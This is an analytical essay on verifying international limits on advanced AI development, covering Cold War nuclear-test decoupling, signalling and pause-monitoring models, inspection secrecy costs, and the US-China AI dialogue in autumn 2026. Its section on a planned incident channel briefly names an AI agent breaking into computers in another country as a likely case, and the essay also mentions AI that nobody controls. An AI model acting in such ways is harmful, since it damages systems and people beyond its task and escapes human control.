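American officials and scientists argued for 40 years about decoupling, a method of cheating by muffling nuclear tests. A nuclear bomb that explodes in a large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock much less than one packed tightly into the ground, so seismographs record what looks like a much smaller explosion. American and Russian experiments confirmed the effect, but people disagreed about how strong it was and who could use it without getting caught.

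Sykes (2000), a seismologist who helped negotiate the 1974 limit on underground tests, traces the dispute from the side of the test ban's supporters in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate*. By his account, the physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter claimed that setting off a 300-kiloton explosion in a cavity could make it look like one of 1 kiloton, and they presented this idea as well tested within about a year of developing it. In 1960 they told Congress that adding a heat-absorbing material such as carbon could raise the factor from 300 to 2,000. Small nuclear explosions in Nevada showed no such gain, and scientists later reduced the original factor of 300 to 70. Sykes believes the original claim did much to persuade the United States to seek only a limited ban in 1963.

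To settle the question, James Killian, President Eisenhower's first science adviser, had urged the government in *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky* to tell the Soviets everything about the "Latter Hole" at the Geneva talks. He also wanted it to propose agreed experiments, including nuclear explosions, because he doubted that anything less would convince people. If the factor proved very large, the United States might have to change or drop its plans for detecting underground tests, but if it proved small, designers of a monitoring system would have solid figures to work from. He hoped this would take two years.

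By the time the Senate debated a comprehensive test ban in October 1999, both sides could use the same factor of 70 and still disagree. Majority Leader Trent Lott, who opposed the treaty, said that a 70-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton test, which the monitoring system would miss. He quoted an intelligence official who thought many countries could build the cavities. Two days earlier, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America had said that only countries with long testing experience could do it, that they could hide yields of no more than a few kilotons, and that they would probably get caught.

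Lott had simply multiplied the decoupling factor by a detection limit, while the societies were asking whether anyone could dig the hole, contain the debris and keep the whole operation secret. Daley describes a wider dispute in which opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treat any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters could stress the difficulty of evasion and the consequences of exposure. Sykes, who clearly took a side, thinks verification had long been a proxy for a larger argument about how to keep the country safe.

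Some of the people involved may have deliberately slanted their views, but nobody had to lie. Beliefs about takeoff are much easier to slant, deliberately or not. Explosions in Nevada could at least bring the factor down from 2,000, but no single experiment can measure the chance that a secret AI lead would be decisive.

### Accusations about AI

Writers already accuse governments of arguing for AI limits in bad faith. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give two reasons for China's interest in AI arms control. They say Beijing intends to cheat, because American law would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party made sure China ignored them. They also say China knows it is behind in models and hardware and would gain if everyone else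 slowed down while it tried to speed up.

The second argument is stronger. It describes a real incentive, which Daley sees for any state that expects to fall behind. But a slower state that honestly feared domination would ask for the same limits, so no one can tell from the request which kind of state is making it. Dodge and Hochberg support the charge that China intends to cheat with analogies to its record on trade agreements, Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control. These analogies are reasons to want good verification, but they fall well short of evidence about what China plans to do with an AI treaty.

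A Chinese official could turn the same reasoning against the United States. A ceiling on training would hold everybody at their current level, which suits whoever is ahead. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent while advancing as fast as possible itself. An official who read their paper as a guide to American intentions might take any American warning about superintelligence as another way to keep China second. That suspicion would rest on the same kind of evidence as Dodge and Hochberg's, an incentive and a record of past behaviour.

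### Signals that cost something

Actions are harder to fake than words. Fearon lists five that states commonly use: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they proved false. An action is informative only if a state with different private information would not want to take it. It can also be dangerous, since mobilising troops to prove resolve may start a war.

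A could check whether B acts as its stated odds imply. A government that calls a decisive lead nearly impossible, yet hoards chips and moves its best researchers to a guarded site, is acting as if it believes otherwise, though ordinary commercial secrecy could explain some of this. Reports that are hard to falsify, such as audited accounts of research spending, fall somewhere between words and actions. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) extends Sobel and Crawford's model to senders who can use both cheap talk and messages that are harder to fake.

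Fearon's two main causes of war are misrepresentation and states' inability to commit to keeping a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers the second the greater danger in a race for superintelligence. The signalling model in Patell and Guest's paper deals with both causes. In it, a leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage, and a follower must decide whether to attack before that happens.

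In this model, the leader's secret is its intentions, not its beliefs about takeoff. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only an aggressive leader gains from dominating the follower. The follower knows only how likely each type is. The leader sends a signal of some size, and the follower then either attacks, which hurts both, or waits. If the follower waits, the leader gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal.

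| Signal | When the leader pays | Does it reassure the follower? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the cost is at least what dominance is worth |
| Refundable cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Yes, on the same condition |

The running example shows why the first two fail. Suppose dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and a war would leave each side 20 worse off. A restrained leader would give as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give as much as 70, because it also wants the 50 from dominance. An aggressive leader would therefore match any gift that a restrained one is willing to make.

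If the leader would lose at least 50 by breaking its promise and using its advantage, even an aggressive leader holds back. The follower still doesn't know which type of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to know. In this model, a signal can reveal the leader's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive leader would rather fight now than hold a decisive advantage without using it, perhaps because it fears the follower would catch up.

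Penalties of that size are hard to arrange. Patell and Guest note that a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a state made far richer by powerful AI, and that such a state might seize back its deposit. A change of government could also turn a restrained leader into one that the penalty can't hold back. The follower should wait only if the chance of this is no more than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If it would lose 20 from war and 200 from domination, the limit is 10 per cent, and a single election could create a greater risk than that.

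All of this assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. If the follower put the chance of that below 10 per cent, it would expect to lose less than 20 by waiting, even against a leader it knew to be aggressive. Patell and Guest think such uncertainty is more realistic and makes reassurance much easier. The uncertainty also gives the leader a good reason to say that a decisive advantage is unlikely, whatever it privately thinks.

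The same logic applies when B wants A to believe that it puts the odds of secret progress being decisive at 1 per cent. Suppose lighter inspection saves any state 3 units. A government that really believes 1 per cent would give up at most 3 units to get it. One that privately believes 10 per cent and plans to cheat would give up as much as 5.4, because it also expects to gain 2.4 from cheating. If A asked for a gift of 4 units as proof of sincerity, only the government that was lying would be willing to give it.

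A forfeit of 6 units, due only if inspectors find a violation in time, does better. If they detect 44 per cent of violations in time, a cheater loses 2.6 units on average, slightly more than cheating is worth. An honest state with a 4 per cent chance of being falsely accused expects to lose only 0.24. To deter a government that privately puts the chance that secret progress would be decisive at 50 per cent, the forfeit would have to exceed 30.

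### What a choice of terms reveals

A can also learn about B's beliefs by offering it a choice. Wolitzky notes that when the listener commits in advance to how it will respond, more is possible than with talk alone. A might therefore propose two versions of a treaty, promise to sign either, and see which B picks.

A can use the contingent treaty to test whether B believes its own estimate of 2 per cent. If it does, the clause that brings in strict inspection adds only 0.8 units (2 per cent of 40) to B's expected loss, before counting the protection B gets against A. If B gives up something worth 5 units to remove the clause, it is acting as if the chance were 12.5 per cent.

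A state may also have honest reasons to resist the clause strongly. If B expects the trigger to be wrong in 4 per cent of non-decisive cases, the chance of strict inspection rises from 2 to about 6 per cent, and B's expected loss from the clause is about 2.4. Fear of espionage can account for the rest of its resistance. Daley expects an inspected state to judge access by the worst that inspectors might learn. If B thinks stolen secrets would raise its loss under strict inspection from 40 to 85, its expected loss from the clause rises to about 5, even though its 2 per cent estimate is sincere.

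A could separate these explanations by comparing how much B would give up to avoid each of two clauses. One imposes strict inspection if the trigger is met, and the other imposes it by lottery, with a 6 per cent chance. A sincere B that fears spies would give up about 5 to avoid either clause. A B that secretly puts the odds of a decisive lead at 50 per cent, and values avoiding strict inspection at the original 40, would give up about 21 to avoid the trigger but only 2.4 to avoid the lottery. Governments are unlikely to agree to a lottery, but A could learn something similar by offering sealed monitors that report only whether B is complying. If B's objections fade, it was probably worried about its secrets.

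The test also works on a state that exaggerates. If A really puts the odds at 80 per cent, replacing the middle standard with the contingent treaty should be worth 11 units to it. If it privately puts them at 2 per cent, the change would be worth only 3.2. B could therefore ask A to pay 8 units towards the cost of monitoring. A would agree if it were sincere, but if it were exaggerating it would refuse unless it expected the monitoring to reveal secrets worth at least 4.8 units. Using monitors that reveal almost nothing beyond compliance would remove that motive.

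B may realise that A is testing its beliefs. If B expects a decisive lead, it can pose as a sceptic by signing the contingent treaty without complaint. But strict terms will then bind B in the case it expects, so the lie gains it little unless it can tamper with the trigger. Objections can also mislead, because a hard bargainer will object to a clause it hardly minds in order to get something for accepting it. A learns more by making B choose between two clauses it dislikes than by listening to its complaints about one.

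## Which standard could rival states both accept?

Even if A knew exactly what B believed, it would still need B to sign the treaty. A standard strict enough to deter cheating may be so burdensome that one side prefers no treaty. Negotiators therefore need a standard with enough monitoring to deter cheating but no more than the less willing state will accept. Sometimes no such standard exists, because deterrence requires more monitoring than that state will accept.

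### A floor and a ceiling

Gan works out both limits for two countries considering a 36-month pause in the most advanced AI development. One country is six months ahead of the other.

| Outcome | Value to each country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| One advances in secret and the other does not respond | 3.2 to the cheater, 0.6 to the other |
| Both race | 1.0 |

These values are based on the assumption that a country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and expects half of that control unless one side advances unopposed. The assumed chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

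Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race and both end up with 1.0. Suppose instead that monitors would make an average of *m* findings a month against a cheater, and that the response window lasts *w* months. The chance of catching the cheater in time is then

1 − e^(−*mw*)

where e is about 2.718. If the cheater is caught in time, its rival resumes work, the race begins and both get 1.0.

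The minimum standard is the one that just deters cheating. A country gains 0.7 by cheating undetected (3.2 − 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it is caught (2.5 − 1.0), so it complies if the chance of detection is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent. With a 12-month window, that requires an average rate of about one finding every 31 months.

To find the most monitoring both countries would accept, Gan assumes that it costs each of them 27 × *m*, where *m* is the average number of findings per month. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is enough for one finding every 18 months. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs only 0.86. A shorter window would raise that cost, because monitors would have to work faster to reach the same 32 per cent chance of detection. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months,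 and in any shorter window it is more than the pause is worth.

The victim also has to be willing to respond. In this example it is, because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan then applies the much higher risks of the takeoff scenario behind the model, in which a race brings an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather be overtaken than join such a race, so the follower has nothing to fear from exposure and monitoring cannot deter it. After about six months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the leader's threat believable, but the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. A government that fears AI as much as MIRI does might also struggle to make its threats convincing.

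### Why the window shrinks during a pause

A pause freezes both countries' AI models but not their data centres. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it to develop AI. A secret project that starts late in the pause therefore has far more computing power than one that starts on the first day, and it takes less time to catch up with the leader's frozen models. That catch-up time is the leader's response window, so the window shrinks during the pause even though the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

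The table converts Gan's ceiling into the highest detection probability that both countries would pay for.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Highest affordable detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 49% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 27% |

Deterrence requires 32 per cent throughout, so the countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. By month 24 the monitoring would still work, but neither country would pay for it. Gan also changes the example in several ways.

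| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The victim needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Both do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes a mutual pause about a third less risky, so complying is worth more and cheating is less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring would let it cover practically the whole pause, since after month 31.8 a secret project would not have time to catch up before the pause ended. The lower cost would also let two countries with equal computing power start an agreement that they couldn't otherwise afford.

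These months aren't forecasts, because Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The game has no false alarms, and it assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen models is enough to win the strategic prize. In the simulation behind the game, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response overtakes those models, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, this follower's cheating isn't decisive. The result that the window shrinks is more reliable than the dates, because it requires only a frozen target and a growing stock of chips.

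A 32 per cent chance of detection would not satisfy a government that plans for the worst case, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formulas, 96 per cent detection at the start would cost each country 7.2, nearly five times what it gains from the pause. Even 75 per cent would cost 3.1, which is still more than the gain. For 96 per cent to be worthwhile, monitoring would have to cost about a fifth as much, or the countries would have to fear racing much more.

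### The price of exposed secrets

Gan counts what countries spend on monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring exposes. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that exposure the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to make a state's weapons programme transparent enough to show compliance, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides may arm.

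Gan's answer could easily change if it included the value of the secrets each country would expose. At the start of the pause, monitoring takes 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains, which leaves 0.64. If a country values its exposed secrets at more than 0.64, it refuses to sign. If it values them at 0.5, it can sign, but cooperation fails shortly before month six instead of in month 18.9.

How much inspectors learn depends partly on the technology. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors have to go inside to find out which, where they may also see valuable commercial processes. AI data centres fall in between. Satellites can find the building, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

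Better sensors don't necessarily make a standard easier for both states to accept. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that technology that reveals more about compliance may also reveal more that is useful in a war. If a new sensor doubles the chance of detecting a violation but triples the military value of what the inspectors see, the inspected state may prefer the old one.

Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about its compliance. The treaty's opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data and faster progress gives people new reasons to doubt. Some of the demands will be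 what Daley calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", though others will address real defects.

His argument is plausible, but the 1963 test ban dispute fits only half of it. Despite fear of spies and doubts about compliance, the United States reduced its demand for inspections. Daley's remedies are meant to encourage that kind of concession. He wants technical bodies to measure how much each monitoring method reveals when inspectors query it repeatedly or combine its results with other data, and he cites work that has done this for six limited tasks. He also recommends that joint tests use agreed assumptions about cheating, which would make it harder for opponents to keep inventing new evasions. He expects this to slow the cycle without ending it.

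### Strict treaties between similar rivals

If danger alone determined how strict verification is, AI negotiators who believed a lead would be decisive could expect a strict treaty. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested this idea on 31 arms control agreements from an Uppsala University database. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features, including how many verification mechanisms it has, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections start automatically.

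Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored higher, but only by about 14 points on average. The exceptions are large.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.7 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.8 |
| INF (American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles) | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
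| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Biological weapons are among the most dangerous on the list, yet the treaty banning them has no agreed verification procedure. Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the highest scores better than danger does. Washington and Moscow each had the motive and means to demand strict checks of the other, and each could offer the same checks in return.

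This is suggestive, but far from proven. The work came from a two-day event in April 2026, and the researchers chose how much weight to give each feature. They scored verification but not symmetry, so they inferred symmetry's influence from the pattern of exceptions. The Iran deal also fits their explanation badly, since it ranks fourth and only Iran had to open its nuclear sites.

Closely matched rivals may be the most likely to accept strict inspection under an AI treaty, and may also need it most. Inspection would be easier to accept because each side would get as much access as it gives, but the rivals would also have less time to respond. In Gan's example, it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter a follower that has as much computing power as the leader.

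### Why a leader would join

The countries Gan describes sign because each prefers a mutual pause to a race. A government that expects to win the race may not have that preference, and inspection can't create it. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when states would prefer a mutual pause.

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND model, two identical countries choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that could substitute for people in most thinking tasks that matter to an economy or an army. The winner gets a first prize and the loser a smaller second prize. If either hurries, both suffer a cost *c* from the added danger. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating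 a hurried one. Hurrying against a careful rival therefore pays when

(0.5 − *x*) × (first prize − second prize) > *c*

Suppose the prizes are 10 and 2 and *x* is 0.3. Hurrying then adds 1.6 to a country's expected prize. If each country's loss from the danger is less than 1.6, both hurry whatever they promise each other. If the loss is greater, mutual care and a race are both stable, because each country will do what it expects its rival to do. Verification is most useful in this second case because each side mainly needs assurance about the other.

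Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep it until AGI arrives. Being careful can then benefit them in each round before AGI. These benefits have to outweigh the temptation to hurry, and the closer AGI is, the less time countries have to enjoy them. If the chance that AGI arrives in any one round rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the benefit per round has to be nine times as large. Countries that wait for clearer evidence may therefore find it harder to agree.

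*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China. In the basic model, each country sabotages the other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated dealings, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make the modeled rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or AI that nobody controls.

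Neither RAND summary of the incentives shows what a leader would do, because the first model's countries are identical and the second depends on shared danger. Roussel and colleagues do distinguish a leader from a follower. In their model, a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses to maximise safety has none. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race and gives the harm from a catastrophe on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

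| Rivals | Both race | Only the leader pauses | They may both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Leader has a 90% chance of winning | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | – | Above 3.7 |

In this model, a clear leader agrees to pause once it thinks a catastrophe would be about as bad as victory would be good, while the follower holds out until it thinks a catastrophe would be nearly four times as bad as that. The leader is easier to persuade because a mutual pause leaves it just as likely to win later, and to win safely. Daley's prospective leader is reluctant because monitoring would warn its rival and weaken a lasting advantage. A leader's attitude therefore depends on whether the treaty preserves its lead, and Gan's shrinking window suggests that the longer a pause lasts, the less of that lead it would preserve.

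The follower needs a different incentive. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of victory, perhaps through guaranteed access to the winner's medicines and technology, the follower would pause at a catastrophe cost of 2.3 instead of 3.7. Without such an incentive, it might sign and then cheat, so the treaty would depend on deterrence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 summit, and the new AI safety institutes. That is reasonable evidence of public and official concern, but it doesn't show what leaders in Washington and Beijing would give up.

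### The four positions compared

The table uses the running case's figures, and assumes for the adaptive position that the parties install the monitors early.

| Position | Whom it deters | Loss from the standard | Secrets exposed | Ratification at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (75% detection) | Rivals that put the odds of a decisive lead at 10% or less | 4 | Some | Critics can say that one violation in four would succeed |
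| Precautionary (97%) | Even a rival certain that a lead would be decisive | 40 | Many, from the start | Reassures those who fear cheating, alarms those who guard secrets |
| Regret (75%, or 75% with a larger penalty) | The same as expected value, or nearly everyone with the larger penalty | 4, or 14 | Some | Looks like an ordinary compromise |
| Adaptive (75%, then 97%) | Nearly everyone, if the trigger comes in time | 10 if the trigger never comes, 46 if it does | Some, then many | Legislators must approve strict terms they may never see used |

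The expected-value and regret positions can lead to the same 75 per cent standard for different reasons. A government that relies on probability estimates and one that distrusts all such estimates could therefore sign the same text without resolving that disagreement.

Ratification is likely to give groups at either extreme more influence. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so it could be blocked by a minority that thinks a 75 per cent standard is too lax or one that thinks 97 per cent concedes too much. The adaptive position gives each group part of what it wants, but both must trust the trigger. China has no comparable legislative hurdle, though its security officials could object to the same inspections.

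Any fixed monitoring effort becomes less effective as the lead changes. In Gan's example, the window for detection shortens over two years, so a 96 per cent chance of timely detection falls to 79 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance falls to 48 per cent. The precautionary standard lasts longest because it starts with the largest margin.

The adaptive position is the only one of the four with a built-in way to tighten, but a trigger based only on capability tests wouldn't work here, because the declared models don't improve during a pause and their scores stay flat while the window shrinks. The treaty would need a second rule tied to the number of chips. In Gan's example, computing power quadruples in the first year and the window shrinks by 28 per cent, so the deadline for detection should shrink by about as much. Alternatively, the parties could cap the total stock of chips, which would stop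 the window shrinking in Gan's model but would be much harder on chip makers.

State A puts the odds of a decisive lead at 80 per cent and state B puts them at 2 per cent, but some version of the adaptive position still looks easiest for both to agree to. Suppose the trigger fires too late in 9 per cent of decisive cases and fires falsely in 4 per cent of the others, leaving aside the cost of early installation.

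| Terms | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 40 | 40 |
| Middle throughout | 44 | 5 |
| Middle until the trigger, then strict | 37 | 6.4 |
| Lax until the trigger, then strict | 39.8 | 3.5 |

For A, a lax start now barely beats strict inspection. A would rather start with the middle standard, which leaves it about 3 units better off and B about 3 worse off. The difference is small enough to trade for something else, such as a larger American or Chinese share of the monitoring bill, depending on which country is in A's position. If the trigger were much less reliable, A would insist on starting with the middle standard, because a late trigger would hurt A far less under that standard.

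### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Real negotiations have not come close to choosing a detection probability. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that after Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, the two countries agreed to a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

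The AI incident channel planned by the US and China raises a small version of the verification problem. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to share. One likely case is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Because each government would report its own failures, the channel would not protect against one that wanted to hide something.

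Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder.

In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also mentioned the incident channel and human control over AI. The agenda he described did not include limits on development or inspections to verify them. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported that officials planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around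 the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. As of 12 November, it was not known whether the meeting would cover verification.
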